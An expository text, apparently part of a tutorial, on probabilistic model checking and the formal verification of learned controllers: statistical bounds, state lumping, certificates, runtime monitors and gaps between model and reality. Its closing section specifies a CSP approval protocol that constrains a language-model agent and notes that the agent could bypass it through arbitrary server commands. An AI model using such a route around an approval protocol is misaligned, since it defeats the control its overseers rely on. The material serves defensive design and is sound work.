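A model checker can compute an exact probability for a learned model, but the model's transition probabilities are estimates. If a robot takes an action 20 times in some state and never slips, a simple count gives a slip probability of 0, although the data exclude only values above 14% at 95% confidence. The problem is worse in large models because every transition needs its own data. Among 100 separate 95% intervals, about five will miss the true value on average. To be 95% confident that all 100 bounds hold at once, a tester can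 require 99.95% confidence for each, which takes about two and a half times as many runs per bound. These bounds still assume that the learner found the right states.

### A robot among people

Many environments include people, whose behaviour nobody can specify exactly. *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) combines a learned model of a person with a model of a robot. The person walks along a pavement, avoids obstacles and picks up litter. The model of the person was learned from experiments in which people performed such tasks in a virtual environment.

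An earlier study had used these data to learn a score for each possible movement, based on the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, piece of litter and point on the path. Junges and colleagues convert the scores into probabilities, using a parameter called the *temperature* that controls how random the person's movements are. If the only options are going straight, with a score of 1, and turning left, with a score of 0, the person goes straight with probability 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.62 at a temperature of 2.

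The data do not always determine which scores apply. If two obstacles are equally close, for instance, the model does not specify which one the person reacts to. Junges and colleagues leave this choice nondeterministic instead of assigning a probability. They write the person and the robot as two PRISM modules that run in parallel and take turns. The result is a stochastic game in which the robot chooses its own movements and an opponent resolves the open choices in the person's behaviour. A robot strategy that is safe in this game is safe however those choices are resolved.

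For larger problems, a fixed rule can settle the ambiguous cases, which turns the game into an MDP. On a grid of 8 × 8 cells, the model checker then calculated how caution trades off against speed:

| Robot's strategy | Crosses within 10 steps without a crash | Crosses within 30 steps without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 92% | 93% |
| More cautious | 90% | 99% |

The game for the same grid has 16 million states. For an 11 × 11 grid it has 74 million, and one check took 70 hours. The model is this large partly because the learned probabilities are nearly all different, so few states are exactly equivalent and the usual methods for merging them barely reduce it.

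Checking the model of the person by itself revealed several faults. Most simulated people took more than 30 steps to cross a 20 × 20 grid, because the model rewards them for reaching points on the path but does not penalise walking in circles. They often walked off the edge of the grid, which the learned scores do not account for. Some scores were outliers that caused strange behaviour in certain situations. Junges and colleagues also think the model probably contradicts some published observations of how people walk, since it has no memory and uses a single temperature for all variation.

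The robot's crash probabilities are exact for this model, but they include no margin of error for the data it is based on. The nondeterministic choices cover only the ambiguities the designers recognised, such as two equally close obstacles. How people react to the robot is also an assumption. In one version the person ignores the robot, and in the other the person treats it as a stationary obstacle.

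## Does building models from parts make verification easier?

The 74 million states in the model of a robot among people are an example of state explosion, the rapid growth in joint states as a modeller combines components. Ten components with four states each can have up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states. Synchronisation rules out some combinations, but the growth usually remains exponential. The model's text grows much more slowly, since each new component adds only a few lines.

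The main argument for process algebras is that a model described in parts can also be analysed one part at a time. This works under certain conditions, and describing the model in parts is not enough to meet them.

### A short model can be slow to check

Sun and colleagues wrote PCSP# versions of existing PRISM models and checked both versions for deadlock, using PAT for PCSP# and PRISM for the originals:

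| Model | States in PAT | States in PRISM | PAT (seconds) | PRISM (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion, N = 8 | 86,966 | 390,068,480 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| Randomised consensus, N = 10 | 997,403 | 7,598,460,928 | 56.1 | 3.3 |
| Dining philosophers, N = 6 | 260,100 | 917,424 | 25.8 | 0.7 |
| Network protocol, N = 3 | 49,101 | 36,850 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

For mutual exclusion, PAT's model had about 4,500 times fewer states than PRISM's, but checking it took six times as long. PRISM was faster on all four models.

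PAT's models are smaller partly because of symmetry. The PRISM models store the local state of each process in global variables. In PCSP#, this information is part of the process itself, which makes the processes interchangeable, so PAT can merge states that differ only in which process is doing what. If the ten components above are interchangeable, PAT only has to distinguish how many of them are in each of the four states, which reduces 1,048,576 cases to 286.

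PRISM is fast because its decision diagrams store a repeated pattern only once, which lets it process millions of states together, whereas PAT handled states one by one. PAT also does not use a model's hierarchy when it computes the answer, as Junges and Spaan (2022) note in *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*. The operators of PCSP# make the model easier to write, but PAT still analyses the combined system as a whole.

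### Merging equivalent states

A tool can shrink a model by merging states that behave alike. The usual criterion is probabilistic bisimulation. It divides the states of an MDP into groups, so that any two states s and t in the same group have the same labels (such as *crash*), offer the same actions, and satisfy

```
Σ_{s′ in C} P(s′ | s, a)  =  Σ_{s′ in C} P(s′ | t, a)
```

for every action a and every group C. The two states may lead to different individual states, as long as the total probability of entering each group is the same. Replacing each group with a single state is known as lumping. Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas, so lumping does not change the result of a PCTL check.

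The PRISM model of the road has 12 reachable states, few enough to lump by hand. Suppose only crossings and crashes matter.

1. Group the states by their labels and available actions. This gives four states at the start of a round, four in which the robot must decide, two after a crossing and two after a crash.
2. Compare the states within each group. In two of the decision states, *go* leads to a crossing, and in the other two it leads to a crash. Split this group into Clear and Car.
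3. Compare again. Every state at the start of a round leads to Clear with probability 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.8 and to Car with probability 0.2, so this group stays together. Nothing else needs splitting.

The result has five states:

```
New   --look-->  Clear with probability 0.8, Car with probability 0.2
Clear --go-->    Crossed        Clear --wait--> New
Car   --go-->    Crash          Car   --wait--> New
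```

The highest and lowest crash probabilities over all schedulers are the same as before. But the model no longer includes the sensor, so it can't be used to check a robot that relies on the sensor. If the reading counts as a label in the decision states, those four states stay separate and the lumped model has seven states. Combining this model with the policy Trusting gives the correct crash probability of 0.01/0.77.

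### Replacing a component with a smaller one

Lumping helps most if a tool can apply it to each component before combining them. If each of the ten components shrinks from four states to two, the maximum number of joint states falls from 1,048,576 to 1,024. Lumping components separately is valid only if the equivalence is a *congruence*, which means that replacing a component with an equivalent one always produces an equivalent system.

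Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026) work out when this holds for PEPA, the process algebra with rates, in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*. They compare three kinds of lumping for continuous-time Markov chains:

| Lumping | States in a group must agree on | What the smaller chain gives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the total rate from each state to every other group | the long-run probability of each group |
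| Exact | the total rate into each state from every group | the same, and all states in a group are equally likely |
| Strict | both | both |

Each kind has a corresponding equivalence between PEPA terms, which also compares action names. Every strict equivalence is also both ordinary and exact, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose a machine starts one of two identical jobs, each at rate 1, and finishes it at rate 5. Ordinary equivalence allows a modeller to combine the jobs into one that starts at rate 2, which reduces the machine from three states to two. Exact equivalence does not allow this, because the total rate back into the idle state is 10 in the original machine and 5 in the smaller one.

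Romanello and colleagues also define a weak version of each equivalence, which ignores invisible steps within a group. All six equivalences still hold after parallel composition and hiding, so a modeller can replace components that run side by side with smaller equivalent ones. The ordinary version that counts invisible steps holds under every PEPA operator. The exact and strict versions can fail when an action is put in front of a process or an alternative is added to it, because this may create a new transition into one of the merged states. They still hold under these operators if the processes contain no recursion, but most agents and environments do.

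Choice is the only operator that can break weak ordinary equivalence. For example, a process that takes one invisible step and then stops is equivalent to one that has already stopped. If each is also given the option of serving a request, they are no longer equivalent, because the first can take its invisible step and lose that option.

Like PEPA, these theorems apply to a learning agent only once its policy is fixed. The lumping results for the exact and strict versions also require that no state has a transition to itself.

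### State abstraction in reinforcement learning

A learning agent also benefits from treating similar states alike, because what it learns in one then applies to the others. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this state abstraction, and one of its main forms comes from Milner's work on bisimulation for concurrent systems. Dean and Givan adapted the idea to MDPs in 1997. Now an *encoder* often does the grouping. This is a neural network that compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers.

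*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, studies encoders φ that preserve the environment's behaviour exactly. The abstract state φ(s) must produce the same observation as s, and its transitions must satisfy

```
P(z′ | φ(s), a)  =  Σ_{s′ with φ(s′) = z′} P(s′ | s, a)
```

The map from the 12 road states to seven meets both conditions. The paper proves that such an encoder always arises from a bisimulation, and that merging bisimilar states always gives one. This is why an encoder trained only to predict rewards and its own next output can find bisimilar states without an explicit search.

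The paper also proves which properties carry over between the two models. If a set of concrete states is safe, meaning that the agent never leaves it, then the set of abstract states that correspond to at least one of those concrete states is also safe. A designer can also propose a safe set for the abstract model and test it on the concrete one. This test is reliable only if every abstract state corresponds to some concrete state, since otherwise the test might miss some abstract states. Similar results hold for value functions and for bisimulations themselves.

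Verification usually needs the opposite direction, from a small model to a large one. For safe sets, this follows from the equation, because if a concrete step could leave the safe set, the matching abstract step would also leave it with positive probability.

The theorems apply only if the equation holds exactly, which is unlikely for a trained network. The paper leaves approximate encoders and practical algorithms to future work.

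Some encoders merge states just because they have the same expected reward, which can be dangerous for verification. If crossing gives a reward of 1 and crashing gives −1, a state with an even chance of each has the value 0, and so does a state in which the robot waits forever. An encoder based on values could merge these two states, although their crash probabilities are 0.5 and 0.

### Distances instead of exact equivalence

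Exact bisimulation often fails to identify equivalent states when the probabilities are estimates. Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.1 on each of two tiles, and a tester records 1,000 attempts on each. The chance of recording the same number of slips on both tiles is only about 3%. Otherwise, the estimated probabilities differ, and the tiles are not bisimilar in the model. Rounding the estimates does not solve the problem, because two almost equal numbers can still round to different values.

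A behavioural distance measures how different two states are. One common version is the solution of

```
d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(s, t, a) ]
```

where W(s, t, a) is the smallest possible average distance between the next states, over all ways of pairing the outcomes of one state with those of the other. Suppose that the two tiles have estimated slip probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12, that they otherwise lead to the same places, and that falling and not falling are a distance of 1 apart. The best pairing matches 98% of the outcomes exactly, so W is 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal rewards, the tiles are 0.018 apart.

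The distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics* proves a general version of this result, which lets researchers turn other exact equivalences into distances without a new proof each time. For the distance above, the highest expected returns from two states differ by at most the distance between them.

States separated by a small distance can still differ greatly in long-run safety. Suppose one state is safe forever, while another leads to a crash with probability 0.001 in each step and otherwise stays unchanged. If a crash is at distance 1 from safety, the two states are only about 0.009 apart, because discounting shrinks the effect of late crashes. But the first state never leads to a crash, while the second eventually does with probability 1. A tool that merges states by distance therefore needs a time horizon or a separate error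 bound for the safety property.

### Assumptions and guarantees

After lumping, the checker still has to combine the components. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this by checking each component against a short description of the others. Junges and Spaan cite several such methods for probabilistic systems whose components run in parallel.

Suppose a robot's sensor should never miss the same car twice. One check covers the sensor alone and shows that it meets this requirement for a whole trip with probability at least 0.98, whatever the robot does. Another covers the robot together with a small process that can produce any readings the requirement allows. It shows that the probability of a crash while the sensor meets its requirement is at most 0.01. Then

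```
Pr(crash) ≤ Pr(sensor fails its requirement) + Pr(crash while the sensor meets it)
          ≤ 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03
```

and nobody had to build the joint model of the robot and the sensor. In CSP, the requirement can be a specification process that the sensor refines, and the modeller can then use it in place of the sensor.

The result is only an upper bound, and the real risk may be much lower, since the robot might survive most sensor failures. Finding a good requirement also takes work, because the robot's check fails if the requirement is too weak and the sensor's check fails if it is too strong. Circular arguments need care too. If the camera works only while the robot drives slowly, and the robot drives slowly only while the camera works, both can fail together. For safety properties, a proof can break the circle by showing that neither component can be the first to fail.

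### Repeated subroutines

A system can also have parts that run one after another. A delivery robot may visit hundreds of rooms and perform nearly the same task in each. Junges and Spaan analyse such systems with a *macro-MDP*, which has one state for each call of a subroutine. The checker solves each subroutine separately, then enters its expected reward and exit probabilities into the macro-MDP.

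Their method saves further time by solving similar subroutines together. In one example, a program sends a token several times over a channel whose quality p varies. Each transmission has two stages, and each stage succeeds with probability p per attempt, so the expected time is 2/p. The checker first bounds this time over the whole range of p, from 0.32 to 0.78, instead of calculating it for every p. A transmission takes between 2.56 and 6.25 steps on average, and the whole program between 7.68 and 18.75. Splitting the range in two narrows the program's bounds to 10.12 and 14.25. The true value is about 12.3, and the checker can keep splitting until the bounds are close enough.

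Four of their benchmarks show how much this helps. The last two columns give the time until the lower bound reached 90% or 95% of the upper bound:

| Benchmark | States in full model | Subroutines | Solving each one (seconds) | 90% (seconds) | 95% (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mail 10* | about 10⁹ | 173,857 | 552 | 21 | 48 |
| *sdn*, largest version | about 10⁹ | 126,337 | 519 | 46 | 394 |
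| *corr 11,8,200* | about 10⁸ | 624 | 689 | 313 | 568 |
| *netw 50,80* | about 10⁸ | 9,801 | 62 | 94 | 112 |

Even solving the subroutines one at a time makes these models manageable, since about 10⁸ states fill the 8 GB of memory that Junges and Spaan allowed. Decision diagrams would not help much, because the subroutines all differ slightly and the models have few repeated patterns. Solving subroutines in groups saved the most time when there were many of them and a rough answer was enough. For *netw 50,80*, grouping was slower than solving each one separately.

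The method requires that the best way to carry out a subroutine is also the best for the whole task. This always holds if the subroutine offers no choices or has only one exit. It can fail if, for example, the fastest way through a room drains the battery that the robot needs for the next one. The exits "battery full" and "battery low" then affect later decisions, so looking at the room alone is not enough to choose the best policy for it. The models are written in PRISM's format rather than as CSP terms, although the division into subroutines resembles the CSP sequence P ; Q.

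### Policies that come with certificates

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) build the policy itself from parts in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. Their algorithm, CLAPS, turns a specification such as "reach the door and then the exit, without touching a wall" into a graph whose arrows are simple tasks, each with a target region and an unsafe region. CLAPS trains a neural network and a certificate for each task it needs, and combines the networks into one policy.

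The certificate is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state. V is at most 1 where the task starts and at least λ in the unsafe region. Until the agent reaches the target, V must fall by at least a fixed amount on average in each step taken from a state where V is at most λ. Since V cannot fall below zero, the agent must eventually reach the target unless V exceeds λ first. Since the average of V never rises above 1, the probability that V ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. With λ = 10, the agent therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least 0.9.

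Žikelić and colleagues prove a better bound. If V can change by at most 0.5 in one step, it needs about 2λ steps to climb to λ, and it tends to shrink during all of them. If it shrinks by an average of at least 1% per step, the bound becomes 1 − 0.99^(2λ)/λ:

| λ | Earlier bound for one task | New bound for one task | Earlier bound for five tasks | New bound for five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
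| 10 | 0.9 | 0.918 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9987 | 0.95 | 0.993 |

The figures for five tasks are the fifth powers of those for one, so small improvements for single tasks matter more in long chains. Multiplying the bounds is valid if each certificate covers every state in which the previous task can end.

These guarantees have no time limit, whereas the region-based methods for continuous states covered at most 20 steps in the experiments described earlier. But CLAPS requires a bounded state space and continuous dynamics that are known, including the distribution of random disturbances. Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a robot moving through nine rooms with random disturbances, and found that they had to divide complex tasks into simpler ones to solve them.

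### Policies without matching parts

Most reinforcement-learning agents have a single network that receives the whole observation and isn't divided into parts that match the environment's. Even if the environment consists of ten separate components, each action can depend on all of them. An analysis of one component then has to allow for every action the network might take in any state of the other nine. The resulting bounds may be too wide to be useful, and the alternative is to build the joint model.

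Such a network can also undo the savings from lumping. Suppose a road looks the same from the left and the right, so a tool merges each state with its mirror image. A trained network may still behave differently on the two sides, for example because it saw more cars from the left during training. If it crashes in 1% of crossings from one side and 3% from the other, no single number is correct for the merged state. A designer can prevent this by training the policy on the merged states, which forces it to treat both sides alike. Otherwise, the tool has to apply the policy first and merge only states in which the network also behaves alike. Similarly, if the ten components are agents with ten different networks, they are no longer interchangeable, and the 286 cases become up to 1,048,576 again.

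A learned component can also break an assumption that another component's proof relies on. The proof for the crossing robot assumes that the sensor is wrong 5% of the time. If a new version of the perception network is wrong 10% of the time, the crash probability for Trusting rises from 1.3% to 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%, even though the robot's policy is the same. A change to the policy can also break the assumption. If the robot learns to cross at a shadier spot, the same perception network may make more mistakes there than in the tests that produced the 5% figure.

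Dividing the policy into parts limits how much a developer must recheck after such changes. If CLAPS retrains the network for one task, the other certificates remain valid as long as the new network starts and ends in the same regions. Updating a single end-to-end network can change its behaviour everywhere.

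## What does a proof about a model say about the real system?

Even if a model checker correctly calculates that the robot from the road-crossing example crashes with probability 1.3%, the real robot can crash more often. The model's probabilities may be wrong, or it may leave out an event or an interaction. The robot's observations may not match the model's states as the proof assumes. The specification may also omit something people care about.

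### Wrong probabilities

Suppose the robot's sensor is wrong with probability e, and the robot follows the policy Trusting, which goes on a clear reading and otherwise waits. In each round it crashes with probability 0.2e and gets across with probability 0.8(1 − e). Its probability of crashing before it crosses is therefore

```
0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8(1 − e))
```

This gives a risk of 1.3% for a sensor error of 5% and 2.7% for 10%, as before, and 5.9% for 20%. A designer who underestimates the sensor error by half also underestimates the risk by about half.

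Over long runs, much smaller errors can matter. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that in every state the model's distribution over next states is within a distance ε of the real one. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the probability of any event over H steps is then wrong by at most

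```
1 − (1 − ε)^H  ≤  H · ε
```

To see why, suppose we simulate the model and the real system side by side with shared random numbers, so that they make the same move in each step with probability at least 1 − ε. All their moves match for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, and an event within those steps can turn out differently only if some move differs. The theorem is about Markov chains, so it applies to an agent with a fixed policy.

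| Steps (ε = 0.001) | H · ε | 1 − (1 − ε)^H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 |

At 1,000 steps the simpler bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The sharper bound is little better, and *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) confirms that it cannot be improved in general. For example, if a model contains no accidents but the real system has one with probability 0.001 in each step, the real probability of an accident within 1,000 steps is 63%, while the probability calculated from the model is 0.

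To keep the error below one percentage point over 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001. Estimating even one transition probability that precisely takes about 18 billion observations, according to Okamoto's formula for sample sizes.

The bound can be far too pessimistic for a particular system. Raising the sensor error from 5% to 10% changes the road's distribution by 0.05, so the bound for ten rounds is 0.40. The crash probability rises by only 0.014, partly because most attempts end in the first round.

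### Missing events

The Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 is an example from outside reinforcement learning. A device and a network exchange messages in a "4-way handshake" to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved the handshake secure and, separately, the encryption that uses the key, and nobody had found an attack on the handshake for 14 years. Then *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, showed how to make a device reinstall a key it is already using. Reinstalling the key resets the counters that prevent the device from using the same number twice with one key, and the encryption depends on those numbers not repeating.

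Both proofs could be correct, because neither covered this interaction between the two parts. In CSP terms, if a model has no event for reinstalling a key, none of its traces can contain the attack. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect it. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and its mechanisms interact so subtly that, according to the paper, there is little hope of verifying them one at a time. Checking components separately saves computation only if the designer has described every way they affect one another.

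### Observations that do not match the model's states

In one of Parker's examples, a parking car uses a neural network to determine which cell of a grid it is in. If the network outputs a neighbouring cell instead, the car may take an action that is safe there but leads to a collision from its real position. A proof about the grid alone does not cover this mistake.

Parker therefore includes the network in the model, so the analysis accounts for the positions that the network misclassifies. But the network in this model receives the car's exact position as input. If a real car has to work out its position from a camera image, that step needs separate evidence.

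### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, trained a cruise controller under a proven requirement that it never hit the car in front. It met this requirement in an accurately modelled environment, but from 12,375 of the 12,848 starting states tested, it braked so often that it fell too far behind the other car.

The controller met the specification because the specification did not require it to keep up. A more accurate model would not have helped. The designer has to test for other kinds of failure, or watch what the agent does and add the missing requirement.

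### Worst cases over ranges of probabilities

If a designer does not know a probability exactly, the model can contain a range instead, as in the robust shields and interval MDPs described earlier. An interval MDP is one kind of robust MDP, a model with a set of possible transition functions. The checker assumes that an opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst probabilities in the set. For the probability of reaching a goal, value iteration then uses the update

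```
V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over allowed P of  Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]
```

The resulting policy reaches the goal with at least the calculated probability in every system whose real probabilities lie within the ranges.

The ranges can come from data. Parker uses intervals with widths derived in the same way as Okamoto's formula. If an action led to a particular result in 200 of 1,000 trials, the 95% interval for that result's probability is 0.2 ± 0.043. The margin grows to 0.073 if the model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and all their intervals must contain the true values at once with 95% confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares intervals of this kind with two other ways of estimating an MDP for a shield. All three approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, but only these intervals give a statistical guarantee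 from a finite amount of data.

The guarantee can still be useless, because it allows every transition probability to take its worst value independently, while the real probabilities often depend on a few shared causes. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable channels. The probability that a message gets through depends on the rover's position and on the channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂, which are the same everywhere.

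Suppose the data put θ₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 and θ₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. If the success probability at some unvisited position is the average of the two, it must lie between 0.65 and 0.8. A method that treats every transition separately would have to allow any value from 0 to 1.

Schnitzer and colleagues built models of several systems from 100,000 simulated runs each, at 99.9% confidence, and calculated the range in which the value of a good policy must lie:

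| Model | States | Value measured | Separate intervals | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 191,868 | probability | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft | 294,458 | probability | 0.628 to 0.92 | 0.754 to 0.85 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | expected reward | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

For the rover, using shared parameters guarantees a success probability of 0.488, while using separate intervals with the same data gives no guarantee. Sharing parameters increased the calculation time from 92 to 115 seconds.

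This method can also reveal that the model's structure is wrong. If messages from the unvisited position succeeded only 30% to 40% of the time, no values of θ₁ and θ₂ would fit all the data. A hill that blocks both channels there could cause this. If the structure is right, such a contradiction occurs with probability at most 0.1% at this confidence level. Separate intervals would not reveal the problem, because each can be correct on its own.

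### Ranges in models built from parts

PRISM can also combine components whose probabilities are given as intervals. It multiplies the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together. Suppose one component works with probability 0.2 to 0.6 and another with probability 0.1 to 0.3. Both then work with probability 0.02 to 0.18. Reaching 0.18 requires the probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, so the probability that only the first works must be 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.42. But the combined intervals allow this probability to be 0.14 even when both work with probability 0.18, which is impossible for the original components.

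Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, found that these impossible combinations made the guarantees 8% to 36% worse on seven benchmarks. A tighter approximation matched the exact result on all seven, to the precision reported. For an aircraft model, it took 44 seconds, while the exact method took 42 minutes.

Learning the components separately also takes less data. For the aircraft model, it took 60,000 simulated runs, while learning the joint model took a million to reach the same guarantee. This works only if the designer knows which components influence one another.

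Sometimes the environment's parameters vary, as when a drone flies in different winds on different days. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) learn an interval MDP for each of several environments sampled from a distribution, then bound the risk that a policy performs below a given level in a new environment from that distribution.

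### Bayesian model checking

Bayesian model checking gives a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity instead of a range. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Model Checking* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) applies it to the probability p that a trained agent satisfies its specification in one episode. All values of p between 0 and 1 start out equally likely. After s successful episodes and v violations, p has the distribution Beta(s + 1, v + 1). The confidence that the agent meets a required probability r is the share of this distribution above r.

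If n episodes contain no violations, the confidence that the agent meets a required success rate r is 1 − r^(n+1). For a required rate of 99%, it therefore takes 298 successful episodes in a row to reach 95% confidence. The program runs episodes until it is confident enough either that the agent meets the requirement or that it does not.

The number is almost the same as in the classical test, but the result is now the probability that this particular agent is good enough, and it depends on the starting assumption. A designer who started from 200 earlier successes in another simulator would need only 98 new ones, but counting the earlier successes would be a mistake if that simulator was easier.

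Belzner and Wirsing also use the confidence during training. The agent's objective puts more weight on avoiding violations while the confidence is low, and more on reward when it is high. Training itself is not guaranteed to be safe. The confidence accounts for having seen few episodes, but not for differences between the real world and the simulator or other source of sample runs that the episodes come from.

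### Justified speculative control

Another approach is to check, while the agent acts, whether reality still agrees with the model. Fulton and Platzer call their version justified speculative control. They describe the system in differential dynamic logic, in which programs combine sequence, choice and repetition with differential equations. This resembles a process algebra, but the programs have no events on which parallel components synchronise, and no probabilities. The proof has the form

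```
init → [ (ctrl ; plant)* ] safe
```

It means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies *init*, then *safe* holds after any number of rounds. In each round, the controller, *ctrl*, picks an action, and then the physics, *plant*, runs for a while. The controller usually permits several actions, and reinforcement learning finds the best of them.

A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, turns the proven model into two tests. The *controller monitor* CM determines whether the verified controller permits an action in the current state. The *model monitor* MM determines whether the last observed change agrees with the model. The agent then repeats these steps:

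```
if MM(previous state, last action, current state):
    choose an action that CM permits
else:
    choose any action
carry out the action, observe the result, update the learner
```

A car moving at 10 metres per second can either accelerate at 2 metres per second squared or coast. The model predicts that after one second of acceleration, the car will be moving at 12 metres per second and will have travelled 11 metres. If the car reaches only 11 metres per second because the road is icy, the model monitor returns false.

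Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment always behaves as the model allows, every state the agent reaches is safe, even during training. This holds for any learning algorithm, because the monitors restrict only which actions the agent can choose. The guarantee extends to the finished policy if the designer supplies a safe fallback policy.

In the cruise-control experiments, the follower could brake, accelerate or keep its speed relative to the car in front. The verified controller always lets it drop back, but lets it close in only if enough distance remains. The results after 100,000 training steps, by number of starting states, were:

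| Environment | Method | Crashes | Falls behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With disturbances | justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbances | ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The zero in the first row agrees with the theorem. Fulton and Platzer's figures show more than five times as many cases of falling behind with their method as with ordinary Q-learning, although they write that there were fewer. Their method did keep a steady distance more often. Ordinary Q-learning is a weak comparison, since it still crashed from 82% of the starting states.

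### After the model is violated

In each step, the disturbances in the table had a 5% probability of moving the cars two units closer together, a change the model does not allow. When the monitor detects such a change, the agent may choose any action, including dangerous ones, and the theorem no longer applies. The agent is restricted to permitted actions again as soon as a later change agrees with the model, but by then the cars may be so close that no permitted action can prevent a crash.

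Fulton and Platzer also tested a version in which the agent, once outside the model, earns reward for getting back to states that the model describes. With disturbances in 50% of steps, the reward reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. With disturbances in 5% of steps, the number fell from 3 to 2. The reward seems to help a little, but it does not restore the guarantee.

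The monitor can also miss a violation, because the theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state correctly. Suppose a radar overstates every distance by 5 metres. The reported distances still change exactly as the equations predict, so the model monitor detects no violation, and the controller lets the car get 5 metres too close.

A later paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), starts with several candidate models, each with its own proof. The agent takes only actions that are safe in all the remaining models, and discards a model when an observation contradicts it. It can also choose actions that help rule out wrong models. As models are discarded, more actions become available.

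In a cruise-control task where the strength of acceleration was unknown, this method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while justified speculative control had 204. The guarantee holds only if one of the original models is accurate and some action is always safe in all the remaining models. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors into Python by hand for these simulations, which leaves another gap between the proof and the software. They point to a verified method for compiling the models, which would avoid this step.

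### Why missing events are harder than wrong numbers

Each interval belongs to a transition that the model contains. If the model allows *go* to lead only to *crossed* or *crash*, wider intervals allow more ways to divide the probability between these two results, but they don't account for a robot that stalls in the middle of the road. Schnitzer and colleagues note that existing methods for temporal-logic requirements often assume that the possible next states of every action are known.

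Even a transition that the model contains causes difficulty if its probability interval includes 0. Suppose a robot's chance of leaving a room in each step is between 0 and 0.1. The robot stays forever if the chance is 0, but eventually leaves with probability 1 if it is even slightly higher. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that verification reduces to analysing an ordinary MDP when the designer knows exactly which transitions exist, meaning that every interval has either a positive lower bound or an upper bound of 0.

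A designer can add a catch-all event, *other*, to the model and assume it always leads to a crash. If 3,000 test rounds contain no unexpected result, the probability of *other* is below 0.1% per round at 95% confidence. The crossing robot's bound then rises only from 1.3% to 1.4%. This holds only if the testers can recognise an unexpected result and the robot later works in the same conditions as in the tests.

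That second condition fails when someone is looking for a weakness. Fourteen years without a known attack on the WPA2 handshake were no evidence of how often an attack would succeed once someone found one.

Monitors, by contrast, can expose a transition that the model rules out from a single observation, but they need many observations to reveal wrong probabilities. A tester needs roughly 300 readings with known correct answers to tell a 10% sensor error rate from a 5% one, with at most a 5% chance of a mistake either way. Over 300 rounds with the worse sensor, Trusting would crash about six times. A monitor can also detect only what it records, so one that logged handshake messages but not key installations could miss the WPA2 attack too.

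## Can these methods cover language-model agents?

The robots and games described so far have a short list of actions and a model that someone wrote in advance. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text and decides which software tools to call and what to write to people. Its tools may reach a company's database, the open web or other agents. Nobody can list all the states of such an environment or give a probability for every transition.

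A designer can still use just a few events to specify the protocol around the agent: which tools it may call, in what order and with whose approval. Specifying the agent's whole effect on the world is far harder, because that requires a model of everything its messages and tool calls might cause.

### A protocol for changing a booking

Suppose that an airline's agent may look up bookings freely but needs the customer's approval for every change. In CSP, with *c* standing for one particular change, such as a move to the evening flight, the rule could be:

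```
Desk       = (lookup → Desk) □ (propose.c → Pending(c))     for any change c
Pending(c) = (approve.c → change.c → Desk) □ (reject.c → Desk)
```

The agent proposes a change and the customer presses a button to approve or reject it. The airline's software runs Desk in parallel with the agent, so a change that Desk does not offer cannot happen. The trace ⟨propose.1, approve.1, change.1⟩ is possible, but ⟨propose.1, change.1⟩ and ⟨propose.1, approve.1, change.2⟩ are not.

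For a finite set of changes, a refinement checker can prove that each change happens only after that specific change is approved. The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent chooses its actions, so it needs no probabilities and holds for any language model, even one that has read malicious instructions.

It does assume that every route to the database goes through the event *change*, that only the customer can press the button, and that the tool makes the change the customer saw. An agent that can also run arbitrary commands on the airline's server might bypass the protocol.

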